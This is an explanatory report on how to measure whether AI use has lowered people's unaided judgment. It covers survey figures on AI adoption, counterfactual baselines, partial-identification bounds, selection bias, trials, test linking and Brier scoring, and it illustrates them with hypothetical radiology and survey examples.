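# Measuring unaided human judgment when most people already use AI

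## What unaided judgment means and how many people AI has reached

Unaided judgment is the judgment a person makes without AI available at the time, such as when a radiologist reads a scan alone, a pupil weighs two sources in an exam hall, or an analyst estimates the probability of an election result. To show that AI has made people worse at it, researchers need to know how well those people would judge if they had never used AI. People who have never used AI could provide that comparison, but they are becoming scarce in some groups.

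Consider a hospital whose radiologists have read chest X-rays with an AI assistant for three years. The assistant marks suspicious areas and the radiologist decides. One morning the hospital switches the assistant off and gives the department 100 archived X-rays, for each of which a biopsy or later follow-up settled the diagnosis. On average the radiologists get 83 right. The managers want to know whether three years of assistance have cost the department anything, and they cannot read that off the 83. The same radiologists might have scored 88 had the assistant never arrived. They might have scored 83 anyway. They might even have scored 79, because working beside a good assistant taught them to notice things they used to miss. (The hospital and its numbers are hypothetical.)

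### Tested without AI, and never shaped by AI

The 83 measures judgment accuracy, meaning how closely a person's answers, probabilities or classifications match a known correct answer or outcome. This excludes much of what people call judgment, such as how well a doctor breaks bad news or how persuasive an essay is, because accuracy is meaningful only where someone can establish the right answer.

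The word "unaided" describes only the test session. The radiologists judged unaided that morning, although none of them had worked that way in years. Their exposure is their accumulated past use of AI, which can vary independently in amount, kind and duration. A doctor who has a chatbot draft letters every day has a lot of exposure, but perhaps none of it is relevant to reading X-rays. A colleague who has had an AI assistant mark lung nodules two mornings a week for three years uses AI less, but nearly all of that use is relevant to the test. A trainee who began last spring may use AI for as many hours each week as the colleague, but has done so for a fraction of the time.

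AI can also influence people who do not use it, through texts, teaching, colleagues or search results. This is indirect exposure. For example, a radiologist who refuses to use an AI assistant still reads reports that colleagues wrote from its output, may have trained under a supervisor who relied on it, and sees an AI summary at the top of the search results when looking up a rare condition.

The hospital lacks the unexposed baseline, the unaided accuracy that the same people would have had without exposure to AI. If *U* is the department's unaided accuracy now and *B* is the unexposed baseline, the hospital has measured *U* = 83 and wants to know *B* − *U*. Nobody can measure *B* directly, because these radiologists were exposed to AI over the past three years. A study has to estimate it from something else, such as other people or older records.

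Being tested without AI is therefore different from never having been shaped by it. An organiser can prevent AI use during a test by taking away phones and locking browsers, but can do nothing on the day about how earlier AI use has shaped participants' judgment.

### What a baseline is for

A measure of unaided accuracy serves three purposes, which do not all require the same number. A hospital that wants to detect a decline needs the unexposed baseline, which is hard to obtain for the reasons just described. A hospital that wants to know whether its radiologists can still catch the assistant's mistakes needs only their current accuracy with the assistant off, above all on the X-rays that the assistant misreads. A radiologist who can reach the right reading only with the assistant's help has little chance of noticing when the assistant is wrong. The second hospital does not need the unexposed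 baseline, because if 83 is too low for safe oversight, it is too low whatever the cause.

The third purpose is to compare AI systems with people. Developers and outside evaluators often compare a model's score with a human baseline, the score of people who worked through the same tasks, and the result can depend on which people they choose. Suppose a model reads 85 of the hospital's 100 X-rays correctly. It beats the present staff, who score 83, but not the 88 that the same staff might have scored without exposure. If exposure does lower accuracy, the same model could fall short of a human baseline from 2021 and beat one from 2026. If a participant in the later group secretly consulted a chatbot, the baseline would also partly measure the chatbot's performance. Reports of human performance on a test should therefore give its date, the conditions, and what is known about the participants'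 exposure.

### How many people use AI, and how often

In most of the populations that pollsters have surveyed, most people do not use AI every day, though discussions of this subject often assume that they do.

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults by Pew Research Center, a non-partisan polling organisation. When asked about chatbots "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", 24% said they used one at least daily, 25% used one less often and 51% did not use one at all. The number of users has grown fast. In August 2024, only 33% said they had ever used a chatbot. That earlier question was also broader, because it included people who had tried a chatbot once and given up, whereas the 2026 question asked about present use.

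Polls that asked about AI use in different ways got different answers. The survey firm SSRS tracks weekly use of AI platforms. Its *Half of Americans Using AI Chat on Weekly Basis* (2026) put the share of US adults at 52% in February, and its *AI Usage in America* (2026) put it at 65% in May. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) also reported 65% for the past week, from a May poll for Elon University. That was up from 52% as well, but the report dates its 52% to early 2025, a year before the SSRS figure. In August, an Ipsos poll of 1,011 adults, the basis of NPR's *A surprising number of Americans use AI for spiritual reasons* (2026), found that 61% had used an AI tool for any purpose. The share of people who have ever used AI cannot be smaller than the share who used it in one week three months earlier. Sampling error may explain some of the gap, since a poll of that size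 has a margin of error of about three points. Wording may explain more, because SSRS reports on seven products by name, and a product's name can remind people of use they don't think of when they hear "artificial intelligence".

Estimates of daily use depend even more on how the question is asked. The research organisation Epoch AI also polls US adults with Ipsos. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) reports that 50% of those polled in the spring had used an AI service in the past week, close to the 49% in Pew's survey who use chatbots. But in the same polling series, only 8% of adults used AI on at least six days a week in March, a third of Pew's daily figure from a month earlier. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that this share had risen to 19% by August. The different thresholds may explain much of the gap with Pew, because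 someone who uses AI at work from Monday to Friday falls below the six-day threshold but could reasonably tell Pew "about once a day". On either measure, far fewer than half of US adults use AI daily.

Pew also asked the same people how often they think they interact with AI, and 51% said at least once a day, which is the one figure above half. But 41% had said the same in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, when few of them can have been thinking of chatbots. The answers seem to reflect whatever people regard as AI, so they are a poor guide to the exposure that could affect judgment.

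Nearly all students use AI in some way, but far fewer use it daily. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a poll of 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates, commissioned in December 2025 by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. It found that 95% had used AI in at least one way that academic year, up from 66% in the 2024 edition, and 94% had used generative AI to help with assessed work. The 95% includes uses such as translation, grammar correction and automatic video captions. Narrower uses were less common, with 61% having asked an AI assistant to explain a concept for assessed work and 12% having put AI-generated text directly into an assignment. The 95% also doesn't measure frequency, so a student who ran one essay through a grammar checker counts the same as one who uses a chatbot hourly. Gallup and the Lumina Foundation did ask about frequency,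 and put daily users at about a fifth of US college students.

The main source for 15-year-olds is PISA, an international test and questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD reports that in the 2025 round, 46% of pupils in its member countries used chatbots weekly or more to help them learn. Its *Student school life and beyond* reports that about one in five used them almost daily for schoolwork, while 14% never or almost never did. The share of non-users differs widely between countries. The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026) puts it at almost 40% in Japan and 4% in Vietnam, so a comparison group of non-users would be much harder to find in Vietnam.

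At work, too, occasional use is much more common than daily use. Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* reports that 52% of US workers in a Gallup poll from the second quarter of 2026 used AI in their jobs, and 15% did so daily. Programmers are an exception. Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* reports that 58% of developers used AI at work every day in February 2026, up from 47% in 2025, and that 68% of those early in their careers did so. This evidence is weaker than Pew's, because the respondents were almost 900 users of a question-and-answer site for programmers, who may not be representative of the profession, and because OpenAI, which sells coding tools, helped to design the research. The figures could be too low as well as too high, since programmers who now take all their questions to a chatbot may have stopped visiting the site.

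The table's figures for daily use by age come from Pew Research Center's *1 in 3 adults under 50 say they use AI chatbots daily* (2026). Where a survey gives only the share of users, the last column is 100% minus that share.

| Population | Source | Daily or almost daily | No use |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, chatbots | Gottfried and colleagues, February 2026 | 24% | 51% |
| – aged 18–29 | Pew Research Center, same survey | 31% | 34% |
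| – aged 30–49 | same | 34% | 39% |
| – aged 50–64 | same | 19% | 58% |
| – aged 65 and over | same | 7% | 77% |
| US workers, on the job | Semafor, second quarter 2026 | 15% | 48% |
| Programmers, at work | Stack Overflow, February 2026 | 58% | not given |
| UK undergraduates, any AI | Stephenson and Armstrong, December 2025 | not given | 5% |
| 15-year-olds, schoolwork, OECD average | OECD, 2025 | about 20% | 14% |

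So among the groups here with a daily figure, only programmers have a majority who use AI every day, with the reservations just given. Most US adults were probably using AI in a given week by May 2026. Not quite a majority of 15-year-olds use chatbots in a given week to help them learn.

The last column is more relevant to someone looking for a comparison group. In February half of US adults did not use chatbots, and about two-thirds of those non-users told Pew that they were unlikely to start within a year. They are older than users on average and differ in other ways that matter for a comparison. Non-users are much rarer among UK undergraduates, at five percent of the December sample, or about 53 students. A researcher who wanted 200 of them would have to screen roughly 4,000 undergraduates.

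### Why these figures understate exposure

People who say they do not use chatbots may still be exposed to AI. Search engines now often place an AI-written summary above their results, and in the Pew survey 60% of adults said they read these summaries, 30% said they did not, and 10% were not sure. Even if all of the 49% who use chatbots also read the summaries, another 11% of adults must read them without using a chatbot. That is at least a fifth, and possibly much more, of the people whom the table lists as non-users. At most 40% of adults have avoided both chatbots and summaries, and that figure assumes that no one who was unsure has read a summary.

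Someone who looks up a disputed claim has to choose which search results to open and decide which to believe, and AI summaries take over this small act of judgment. *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* (Southern, 2026) cites an earlier Pew study in which people clicked on an ordinary search result 8% of the time when the page carried an AI summary and 15% when it did not. The study counted clicks, so it cannot show whether anyone's judgment changed, but it suggests that people who would call themselves non-users may be getting less practice at comparing sources.

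Respondents can report only the AI use they recognize. When Pew asked for the first type of AI that came to mind, 29% named chatbots and 3% named search engines. A person who thinks of AI as a chatbot may read AI summaries every day and sincerely say that AI plays no part in their life.

The survey questions cover only some kinds of AI use, so people classed as non-users may still have used AI. Someone who used ChatGPT heavily for a year and then stopped is a non-user in Pew's 2026 figures. The PISA figure of 14% for non-use covers only schoolwork, so it can include a 15-year-old who talks to a chatbot all evening about other things. Gallup's figures cover only use at work.

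How often people use AI also shows little about how they use it. In Rainie and Anderson's Elon poll, 39% of users said they were growing overly dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves. These are self-reports, and many people may overestimate or underestimate their dependence. Still, relying on a model instead of thinking is presumably the kind of use most likely to affect unaided judgment, and a count of days per week doesn't distinguish it from making pictures for fun.

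These surveys barely measure indirect exposure through other people. About six in ten 15-year-olds told the OECD that teachers had asked them to assess the quality of AI-generated information in class, so some pupils who never use a chatbot themselves will have read AI output. According to Semafor, 47% of US employees say their organisation has adopted AI tools, and writing and editing are among the most common uses. Colleagues who don't use AI still receive the resulting memos and reports, which partly shape their views. A study that needs unexposed participants should therefore ask about AI search summaries, past use and the AI use of teachers and colleagues, preferably product by product. Even then, it will find people with little exposure more easily than people with none.

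## What a claim of decline compares, and why one measurement cannot support it

The claim that AI has made people worse at judging means that their unaided accuracy today is lower than their unexposed baseline. Nobody can measure that baseline directly, so the conclusion depends on what researchers assume about it.

### Decline as a difference between two histories

Let *e* be a person's history of exposure, *J*(*e*) their unaided accuracy after it, and *J*(0) their unexposed baseline at the same moment. The decline is then

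*J*(0) − *J*(*e*).

For the hypothetical hospital this is the earlier *B* − *U*, and a negative value would mean that exposure has made the radiologists better. Earlier technologies give some reason to take that possibility seriously. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculator use improved pupils' problem-solving skills. The paper hypothesises that generative AI might break this pattern, because it takes over composing the argument as well as doing the sums.

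The missing baseline is an example of a problem that arises wherever researchers study causes. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026), a paper about software agents, credits the potential-outcomes framework to Rubin (1974). In this framework, each person has one outcome for every history they might have had, but only one of those histories happens, so researchers can observe only one outcome. Holland (1986) called this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

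Decline in this sense means scoring lower than one would have without using AI, which is different from scoring lower than before. If a radiologist's score falls from 86 to 83 as her eyesight ages, she has not declined if it would have fallen to 83 without AI too. A colleague whose score has stayed at 83 for three years has declined if reading scans without AI over that time would have raised it to 87.

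*J* is also specific to a task. Margondai and colleagues describe research on pilots in which automation left manual flying skills largely intact but weakened the ability to diagnose a failure and decide what to do next. A test of manual flying alone would not have detected that decline. Averages can also hide changes. If half a department loses 6 points and the other half gains 6, the average decline is zero.

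The zero in *J*(0) means that the person doesn't use AI, but the rest of the world stays as it is, including colleagues who use AI and search results with AI summaries. Someone who claims that AI has damaged a whole society's judgment is comparing the present with a world in which nobody used AI. These two baselines could differ considerably if indirect exposure affects judgment.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026) formalise the idea similarly in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*. They consider people who make a series of decisions, such as doctors diagnosing one patient after another. Their "skilling effect" at decision *t* is the average outcome when people had assistance on every earlier decision and lose it at *t*, minus the average outcome when they never had it. They subtract in the opposite order from the formula above, so a negative skilling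 effect means deskilling. They say that how to measure deskilling rigorously is still an open question.

Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) make a similar subtraction in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a mathematical model of two abilities, reasoning about new problems and accumulated knowledge. They obtain the baseline by switching off the model's AI terms and calculating the level at which each ability settles. Decline means that each ability ends up below its baseline, though the model also allows a mixed outcome, in which one rises and the other falls. But they chose the model's parameter values to give a plausible course of ageing, so the baseline is an assumption and the model can't show whether anyone has declined.

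### Six claims that people run together

The best-known field evidence comes from a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025), which Margondai and colleagues review. The study compared procedures that experienced endoscopists performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced an AI assistant. The share of procedures in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the same figures as what happens when doctors suddenly lose access to the technology, which is a different claim from saying that they have lost a skill. The article's discussion of deskilling also includes young lawyers who come to depend on AI, office workers who find their tasks easier, and falling wages.

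At least six claims are in circulation, and they require different comparisons.

**Skill loss** means that people had an ability and no longer have it. The comparison is *J*(0) − *J*(*e*) for people who were already competent before they used AI. Their earlier scores are a natural starting point, because an established expert would probably have stayed near them without AI. The colonoscopy study takes this approach, and the published objections concern whether anything else changed in the meantime. The patients seen before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection rates, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. It also included only 19 endoscopists.

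**Skill non-formation** means that people never acquired an ability because AI did the work while they were learning. An earlier score is a misleading baseline for measuring it. Suppose a trainee uses an assistant all year and goes from reading 55% of X-rays correctly to 70%, but would have reached 78% by practising alone. A researcher who compares her only with her earlier self will report a 15-point improvement and miss the 8-point decline relative to what she would have achieved alone. To detect that decline, the researcher has to compare her with trainees at the same stage who learned without AI.

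**A brief after-effect** is a drop that follows the removal of AI and soon passes. A radiologist who has worked with an assistant for years may spend the first morning without it waiting for marks that do not appear, and return to normal within a week. To detect this, researchers have to test the same people several times after the removal. The hypothetical hospital tested its staff on the morning it switched the assistant off, so its 83 may include an after-effect. Wang and Baiocchi's skilling effect may also include one, because it compares people at the first decision after assistance ends. Jolakoski and colleagues note that the early studies of AI do not establish a decline that persists after the assistance is gone.

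**Lower effort** means that people could still judge as well as before but no longer try as hard. Margondai and colleagues cite a survey of 319 knowledge workers by Lee and colleagues, in which people with more confidence in AI did less critical thinking when they used it. The survey covered work done with AI, and the habit may or may not carry over to unaided work. Researchers could test this by paying some exposed and some unexposed participants for correct answers. If the exposed group does worse than the unexposed group without payment but equally well with it, the difference lies in effort. An employer may care about lower effort as much as lost ability, but the two need different remedies.

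**A fall between generations** means that today's 20-year-olds judge less well than 20-year-olds did some years ago, as measured by the same test. Such a fall could happen without anyone losing a skill and without AI playing any part, since schooling and the mix of test-takers also change. To attribute the fall to AI, a researcher still needs *J*(0) for the younger group. Following people over time does not automatically solve the problem, because ageing, differences between birth cohorts and practice at the test are hard to separate. Jolakoski and colleagues cite simulations in which leaving out cohort differences produced an apparent gain from retaking a test when the true gain was zero.

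**Falling short of a job's standard** is the one claim that needs no unexposed baseline. If a hospital requires radiologists to read 85 of 100 archived X-rays correctly without help, the relevant comparison is

*J*(*e*) < 85,

and *J*(0) does not appear in it. Someone does have to justify the standard. Kevin Crowston, an information scientist whom Communications of the ACM interviewed, proposes a set of "non-negotiable" skills that includes being able to verify a calculation, write clearly and analyse information. A hospital could base its standard on how many missed tumours it is prepared to accept. If it instead sets the standard at whatever its staff managed before AI, it needs old records after all. Meeting the standard also doesn't rule out a decline, since a department that would have scored 92 and now scores 86 passes.

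Some of these claims can be true at once. In the colonoscopy study, a lasting loss of skill, a brief after-effect, reduced effort and a change in the patients could each have contributed to the six-point fall, and the two percentages are not enough to tell how much each contributed. People can also get worse at working *with* AI over time, for example by accepting its suggestions too readily. Wang and Baiocchi call the change in assisted performance with repeated use the habituation effect. It involves no unaided judgment, so it is not evidence of decline in the sense used here.

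### How much a single score leaves open

Jacob Sherson, who directs a research centre on human and machine intelligence at Aarhus University, told Communications of the ACM that deskilling will be "visible only in hindsight". Hindsight alone will not be enough to show it, because in ten years researchers will have many more measurements of *J*(*e*) but still none of *J*(0) for the people who used AI.

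In an invented example, a research team tests people who use AI every day, and they average 68% without it. With no other measurement, the team knows only that *J*(0) is between 0% and 100%. The decline could therefore be anywhere from 0 − 68 = −68 points, which would be a large improvement, to 100 − 68 = +32 points. The team can't tell from this one score whether daily use made these people's judgment worse or better, or had no effect.

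The economist Charles Manski introduced this kind of reasoning in 1990. As *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains, he kept the observed quantities as they were and set each unobserved one to its logical extremes, which gives a range of possible effects, known as bounds. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity "partially identified" when the data are compatible with more than one value. It also shows that bounds without any assumptions are as wide as the outcome's scale. In the example, that is 100 points. Before the test, the decline could have been anything from −100 to +100, so the test has halved the range but doesn't show whether there was a decline.

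The team can narrow the range by assuming that people do at least as well as guessing. On yes-or-no questions, this puts *J*(0) at 50% or more and the decline between −18 and +32 percentage points. Testing more daily users would not narrow the range further, because it would make the estimate of *J*(*e*) more precise without providing the missing value, *J*(0). *Partial Identification*, an interactive teaching page, includes a simulation in which the bounds stay equally wide as the sample grows from 100 to 5,000.

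So the team also tests people who do not use AI, and they average 71%, 3 points higher than the daily users. This gap equals the decline only if the daily users would also have averaged 71% had they never used AI. They might have scored higher, for instance if people with more education take up AI sooner, or lower, if people turn to AI because they find the task hard. Either would be selection bias, a difference between groups that comes from who is in them.

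The team therefore has to say how large the selection bias could be. If it could be 5 points in either direction, *J*(0) is between 66% and 76%, and the decline is between −2 and +8 points.

| What the team assumes about non-users' 71% | Range for *J*(0) | Range for the decline |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the figure is ignored) | 0% to 100% | −68 to +32 points |
| Within 5 points of *J*(0) | 66% to 76% | −2 to +8 points |
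| Within 2 points of *J*(0) | 69% to 73% | +1 to +5 points |
| Exactly equal to *J*(0) | 71% | +3 points |

The test scores are the same in every row. With a limit of 5 points, the team cannot say whether AI use has harmed or improved judgment, but with a limit of 2 points, they can say that it has harmed it. They can conclude that there was a decline only if they can defend a limit smaller than 3 points, the observed difference between the groups. Two researchers could therefore agree on the data from such a study and disagree only about selection.

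These ranges leave out sampling error. If each group has 200 people and individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between the two averages has a 95% margin of error of about 2 points. Adding that margin at both ends widens the range of +1 to +5 to roughly −1 to +7, so the difference could again go in either direction. Larger groups would bring the range back towards +1 to +5, but could not make it narrower than that.

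### Where the assumptions come from

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, set out the general form of the argument for two groups observed at two dates, where only one group has received some treatment by the second date. Analysts who want a single number for the average the treated group would have had without treatment usually assume an exact equality. They may assume that the group would have kept its earlier average, matched the untreated group's average, or changed by the same amount as the untreated group, which is the assumption behind difference-in-differences. Dominitz and Manski point out that these assumptions generally give different answers and that all of them may be false.

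Their alternative, which Manski developed with John Pepper, replaces "equal" with "no further apart than a stated limit". They call this a bounded-variation assumption. The limits of 5 and 2 points in the example are assumptions like this.

Analysts can also combine several such assumptions, which can narrow the range or expose a mistake. Suppose the team finds that the same daily users averaged 74% on the same test in 2021, before any of them used AI. The team assumes that, without AI, this average would have moved by at most 2 points since then, which puts *J*(0) between 72% and 76%. Applying the same 2-point limit to the non-users' scores puts it between 69% and 73%. Both assumptions can be true only if *J*(0) is between 72% and 73%, which makes the decline 4 to 5 points. But if the team sets both limits at 1 point, the 2021 scores give a range of 73% to 75% and the non-users' scores give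 70% to 72%. These ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong.

Real disputes have depended on such choices. In *How Do Right-To-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, Manski and Pepper studied US laws that allow citizens to carry handguns. Dozens of earlier studies had failed to produce agreement on the subject. Under some of Manski and Pepper's assumptions, the data did not show whether the laws raised or lowered crime. Under other assumptions, the laws increased some crimes and decreased others. *Deterrence and the Death Penalty* used state-level data from 1975 and 1977. Some assumptions implied that capital punishment increases homicide, and others implied that it deters homicide. Manski and Pepper recommend that researchers report results under a range of assumptions, from weak to strong, so that readers can see which assumption produces which conclusion.

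A small limit on selection bias makes it easier to get a clear answer, but the answer is only as credible as the limit. Manski stated the general rule in a 2003 book, quoted in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023): "The credibility of inference decreases with the strength of the assumptions maintained." The limit therefore needs its own evidence. A limit of 2 points would be fairly easy to defend if the future daily users and the future non-users had scored within a point of each other on a similar test in 2021, but not if they had differed by 6 points. A researcher without such evidence can still report how small the bias would have to be for the conclusion to hold, and let readers judge whether that is plausible.

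Even a well-supported limit is somewhat arbitrary, because it allows a bias of 2.0 points but rules out one of 2.1. Dominitz and Manski's newest proposal lets analysts assign each possible value of the bias a degree between 0 and 1, according to how seriously they take it. Analysts still have to use judgment to choose the degrees, but they no longer need a sharp cut-off.

### Why finding no decline is not reassuring by itself

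The missing baseline is an equal problem for the claim that AI has done no harm. Suppose the non-users had also averaged 68%, the same as the daily users. If selection bias could be 5 points either way, the decline would lie between −5 and +5 points. If the daily users were more able to begin with, the equal scores could hide a 5-point loss. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews the evidence on learning and concludes that no finding so far supports a claim about the whole population in either direction.

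Studies that find "no significant difference" have a further weakness. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if there were no difference. A small study will often miss a real difference because its margin of error is large. For example, critics of the colonoscopy study noted that two other outcomes, adenomas per procedure and the detection of advanced lesions, did not fall significantly. Margondai and colleagues consider this hard to reconcile with genuine skill loss. How much weight this evidence deserves depends on how large a fall the study could have missed, which readers cannot judge from the words "not significant" alone.

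Researchers who want to show that any decline is too small to matter can use equivalence testing. Before collecting data, they choose the smallest difference that would matter, say 3 points. They then test whether they can rule out a difference that large in either direction, usually by calculating a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checking that the whole interval lies between −3 and +3. Suppose non-users score half a point more than daily users, and scores again have a standard deviation of 10. With 30 people in each group, the interval runs from about −4 to +5. The difference is not significant, but the researchers cannot rule out a decline of 4 points, so the result is inconclusive. With 400 people in each group, the interval runs from about −0.7 to +1.7, and they can claim that the two groups are equivalent. If they care only about harm, they can test the upper limit alone.

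This shows that the two groups score about the same, but not that AI use has had no effect. If selection bias could be 2 points in either direction, the interval of −0.7 to +1.7 widens to −2.7 to +3.7, and a decline of more than 3 points is possible again. A larger sample reduces sampling error but not selection bias. A convincing claim of no harm therefore needs a margin chosen in advance, enough participants and a defensible limit on the bias.

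### Whether small trials could replace a population baseline

A critic might say that researchers can avoid this trouble by assigning half of a group at random to work with AI for a few weeks, then testing everyone without it. Random assignment makes the two halves alike on average, so the half that worked without AI supplies the missing score and nobody has to guess at the selection bias. On this view, repeating such trials with many tasks and many kinds of people should show what AI does to judgment, so researchers would not need to reconstruct how a whole population would have judged.

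The critic is right that this is the best way to find out whether AI use *can* lower unaided accuracy. But a trial of this kind estimates a different quantity from the decline that has already taken place. In Wang and Baiocchi's definitions, time starts at the beginning of the trial, so their "never assisted" group consists of people who have had no assistance since then. In 2026, many of these people will arrive with years of AI use behind them. If *h* is the history they bring and *a* is the use that the trial adds, the trial estimates

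*J*(*h*) − *J*(*h* + *a*),

whereas the decline is *J*(0) − *J*(*h* + *a*). The two are equal only if the earlier history made no difference.

Suppose that a group of office workers would have scored 73% with no exposure to AI, but past use has brought them down to 69% by the time they join a trial. After another month of use, the AI half scores 68% and the other half still scores 69%. The trial correctly measures an effect of 1 point, although the AI half is now 5 points below its score with no exposure. Repeating the trial twenty times with similar people would only make the estimate of that 1 point more precise. Asking some participants to give up AI for a month would not measure the earlier 4-point loss either, because it would show only how much people regain in a month, and some of what they lost may take longer to return or never return.

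Trials also leave out influences that a whole population experiences. Wang and Baiocchi assume that one participant's access to AI does not affect another's decisions, and they acknowledge that this often fails in practice. Researchers can reduce the problem by assigning whole hospitals or sites instead of individuals, but they cannot assign some participants to a country where teachers, colleagues and search engines do not use AI. Wang and Baiocchi also set long-run effects aside, because estimating them would require either very large datasets or strong assumptions. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour may change with repeated use, which suggests that even medium-term effects have had little attention.

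Some trials come much closer to measuring *J*(0). If the participants have never used AI for the task, and their other AI use has little bearing on it, then *h* is close to zero for that task. A trial of a new scan-reading tool among radiologists who have always read scans without AI would meet this condition, but it has to be run before the tool is in general use.

Trials can also help set the limits in a bounding argument, for instance by showing how much a month of a certain kind of use lowers accuracy. But a researcher who finds a loss of 1 point after a month cannot multiply it by 36 to get the loss after three years. The effect might level off after the first few weeks, or grow as people stop practising altogether.

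## Choosing the tasks and scoring accuracy

To estimate *J*(0) − *J*(*e*), researchers must first define *J* by choosing which tasks people will do and how to score their answers. A poor choice can produce an apparent decline when nobody's judgment has got worse, or hide a real decline.

### What makes a task usable

A usable task has a known correct answer. In *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024) showed 732 people 160 photographs of faces and asked how likely it was that each person pictured was over 21. The researchers knew the ages of the people in the photographs and left out anyone who could have been exactly 21.

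Professional tasks are harder to score. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied 227 radiologists reading archived chest X-rays. Most of the conditions the radiologists looked for have no definitive test. Where a test exists, whether a patient gets it depends partly on the radiologist's recommendation, so an answer key made only from confirmed diagnoses would contain few of the abnormalities that radiologists had overlooked. The team instead defined accuracy as agreement with the combined opinion of five chest specialists with at least ten years' experience.

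In a study of whether unaided judgment is declining, the specialists who write the answer key may also have come to rely on AI. If so, their errors may resemble the participants' errors, and the participants will look more accurate than they are. Researchers can limit this problem by using the same key in every round of testing and recording how much the specialists used AI.

Difficulty matters because scores on very easy and very hard tests barely change when ability changes. The Rasch model, a standard model of test answers, treats the log-odds of a right answer as the person's ability minus the item's difficulty. In that model, a loss of ability that lowers a score from 50% to 38% on a moderately difficult test lowers it only from 95% to 92% on an easy one. Scores near the maximum are called ceiling scores, and scores near what guessing would produce are called floor scores.

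The task should also resemble the decisions the claim is about. Judging ages from photographs needs no training, so Caplin and colleagues could recruit hundreds of people online, but a decline on that task would be weak evidence about doctors' judgment. Even a professional task can leave out important information. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made better diagnoses when they also saw the patient's clinical history, which they normally have at work. A test that shows only the X-ray may therefore underestimate how well they judge in practice.

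Finally, researchers need items they can reuse. A question about who holds a public office goes out of date, and a forecasting question is useless once everyone knows the outcome. Participants may also remember items. In one of their designs, Agarwal and colleagues waited at least two weeks before showing a radiologist the same patient again. They found no sign that session order affected diagnostic quality, but radiologists got faster as they became familiar with the software. A gain in speed between two rounds is therefore weak evidence of a gain in skill.

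### Linking tests from different years

Researchers who compare scores from 2021 and 2026 rarely want to give the same test twice, because some items leak and others go out of date. They can keep some old items as anchors and replace the rest.

In an invented example, a 2021 group averages 70% on a 40-item test and also scores 70% on the 20 items that are later reused. In 2026, a new group takes a test with those 20 items and 20 new ones. It scores 65% on the shared items but averages 73% overall because the new items are easier and it scores 81% on them. If the gap on the shared items also applies to the 20 dropped items, the 2026 group would have scored about 65% on the whole 2021 test, 5 points below the 2021 group. Testing organisations usually make this adjustment with the Rasch model or a related model, because a 5-point difference represents a different change in ability in the middle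 of the scale than near the top.

The adjustment works only if the shared items still measure the same thing. This condition is called measurement invariance. It holds if two people of equal ability have the same chance of answering an item correctly, whichever group or year they belong to:

*P*(correct | ability, year) = *P*(correct | ability).

Suppose an anchor item from 2019 shows a fraudulent email full of spelling mistakes. Fraudsters can now use AI to write fluent emails, so people in 2026 may have stopped treating bad spelling as a warning sign. They could do worse on this item than people did in 2019 while being just as good at spotting the frauds they now receive.

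Researchers can look for such items by comparing the anchors with one another. If 19 of the 20 have become slightly harder and one has become much harder, something has probably happened to that one, and researchers can recalculate the link without it. But this check cannot detect a change that affects all the anchors equally, because such a change looks the same as a change in ability. To detect that, researchers need evidence from outside the test, such as specialists' opinions on whether the clues in each item are still the ones that matter at work.

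### Proportion correct and the Brier score

The simplest score is the proportion correct, the number of right answers divided by the number of items. It is easy to explain, but it depends on the mix of cases. If 90 of 100 X-rays are normal, someone who calls every X-ray normal scores 90%. The proportion correct also does not measure how sure people were, although a doctor who is 55% sure of a diagnosis should act differently from one who is 95% sure.

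If participants give probabilities, researchers can use the Brier score. For *n* items, with *p* the stated probability that something is the case and *o* equal to 1 if it was and 0 if it was not, the score is

Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *o*)².

A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. An 80% forecast adds (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 to the sum if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

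Because the difference between *p* and *o* is squared, people minimize their expected penalty by reporting their true belief, whatever it is. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. For example, someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they say 100%. If the penalty were the plain distance between *p* and *o*, the same person would expect 0.42 for saying 70% and 0.30 for saying 100%, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Caplin and colleagues paid participants under a proper rule, in which the score on one randomly chosen photograph set the chance of winning a $5 bonus. They gave few details of the formula and told participants that honest answers gave them the best chance of winning.

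The Brier score can get worse for two quite different reasons, and researchers can separate them. They group the answers by stated probability and write *f* for the share of each group in which the event happened, and *b* for the share overall. Averaging over all answers,

Brier = average of (*p* − *f*)² − average of (*f* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*).

The first term measures calibration and is zero if events given an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. The second, often called resolution, is larger when people better separate the events that happen from those that don't. The third depends only on the cases.

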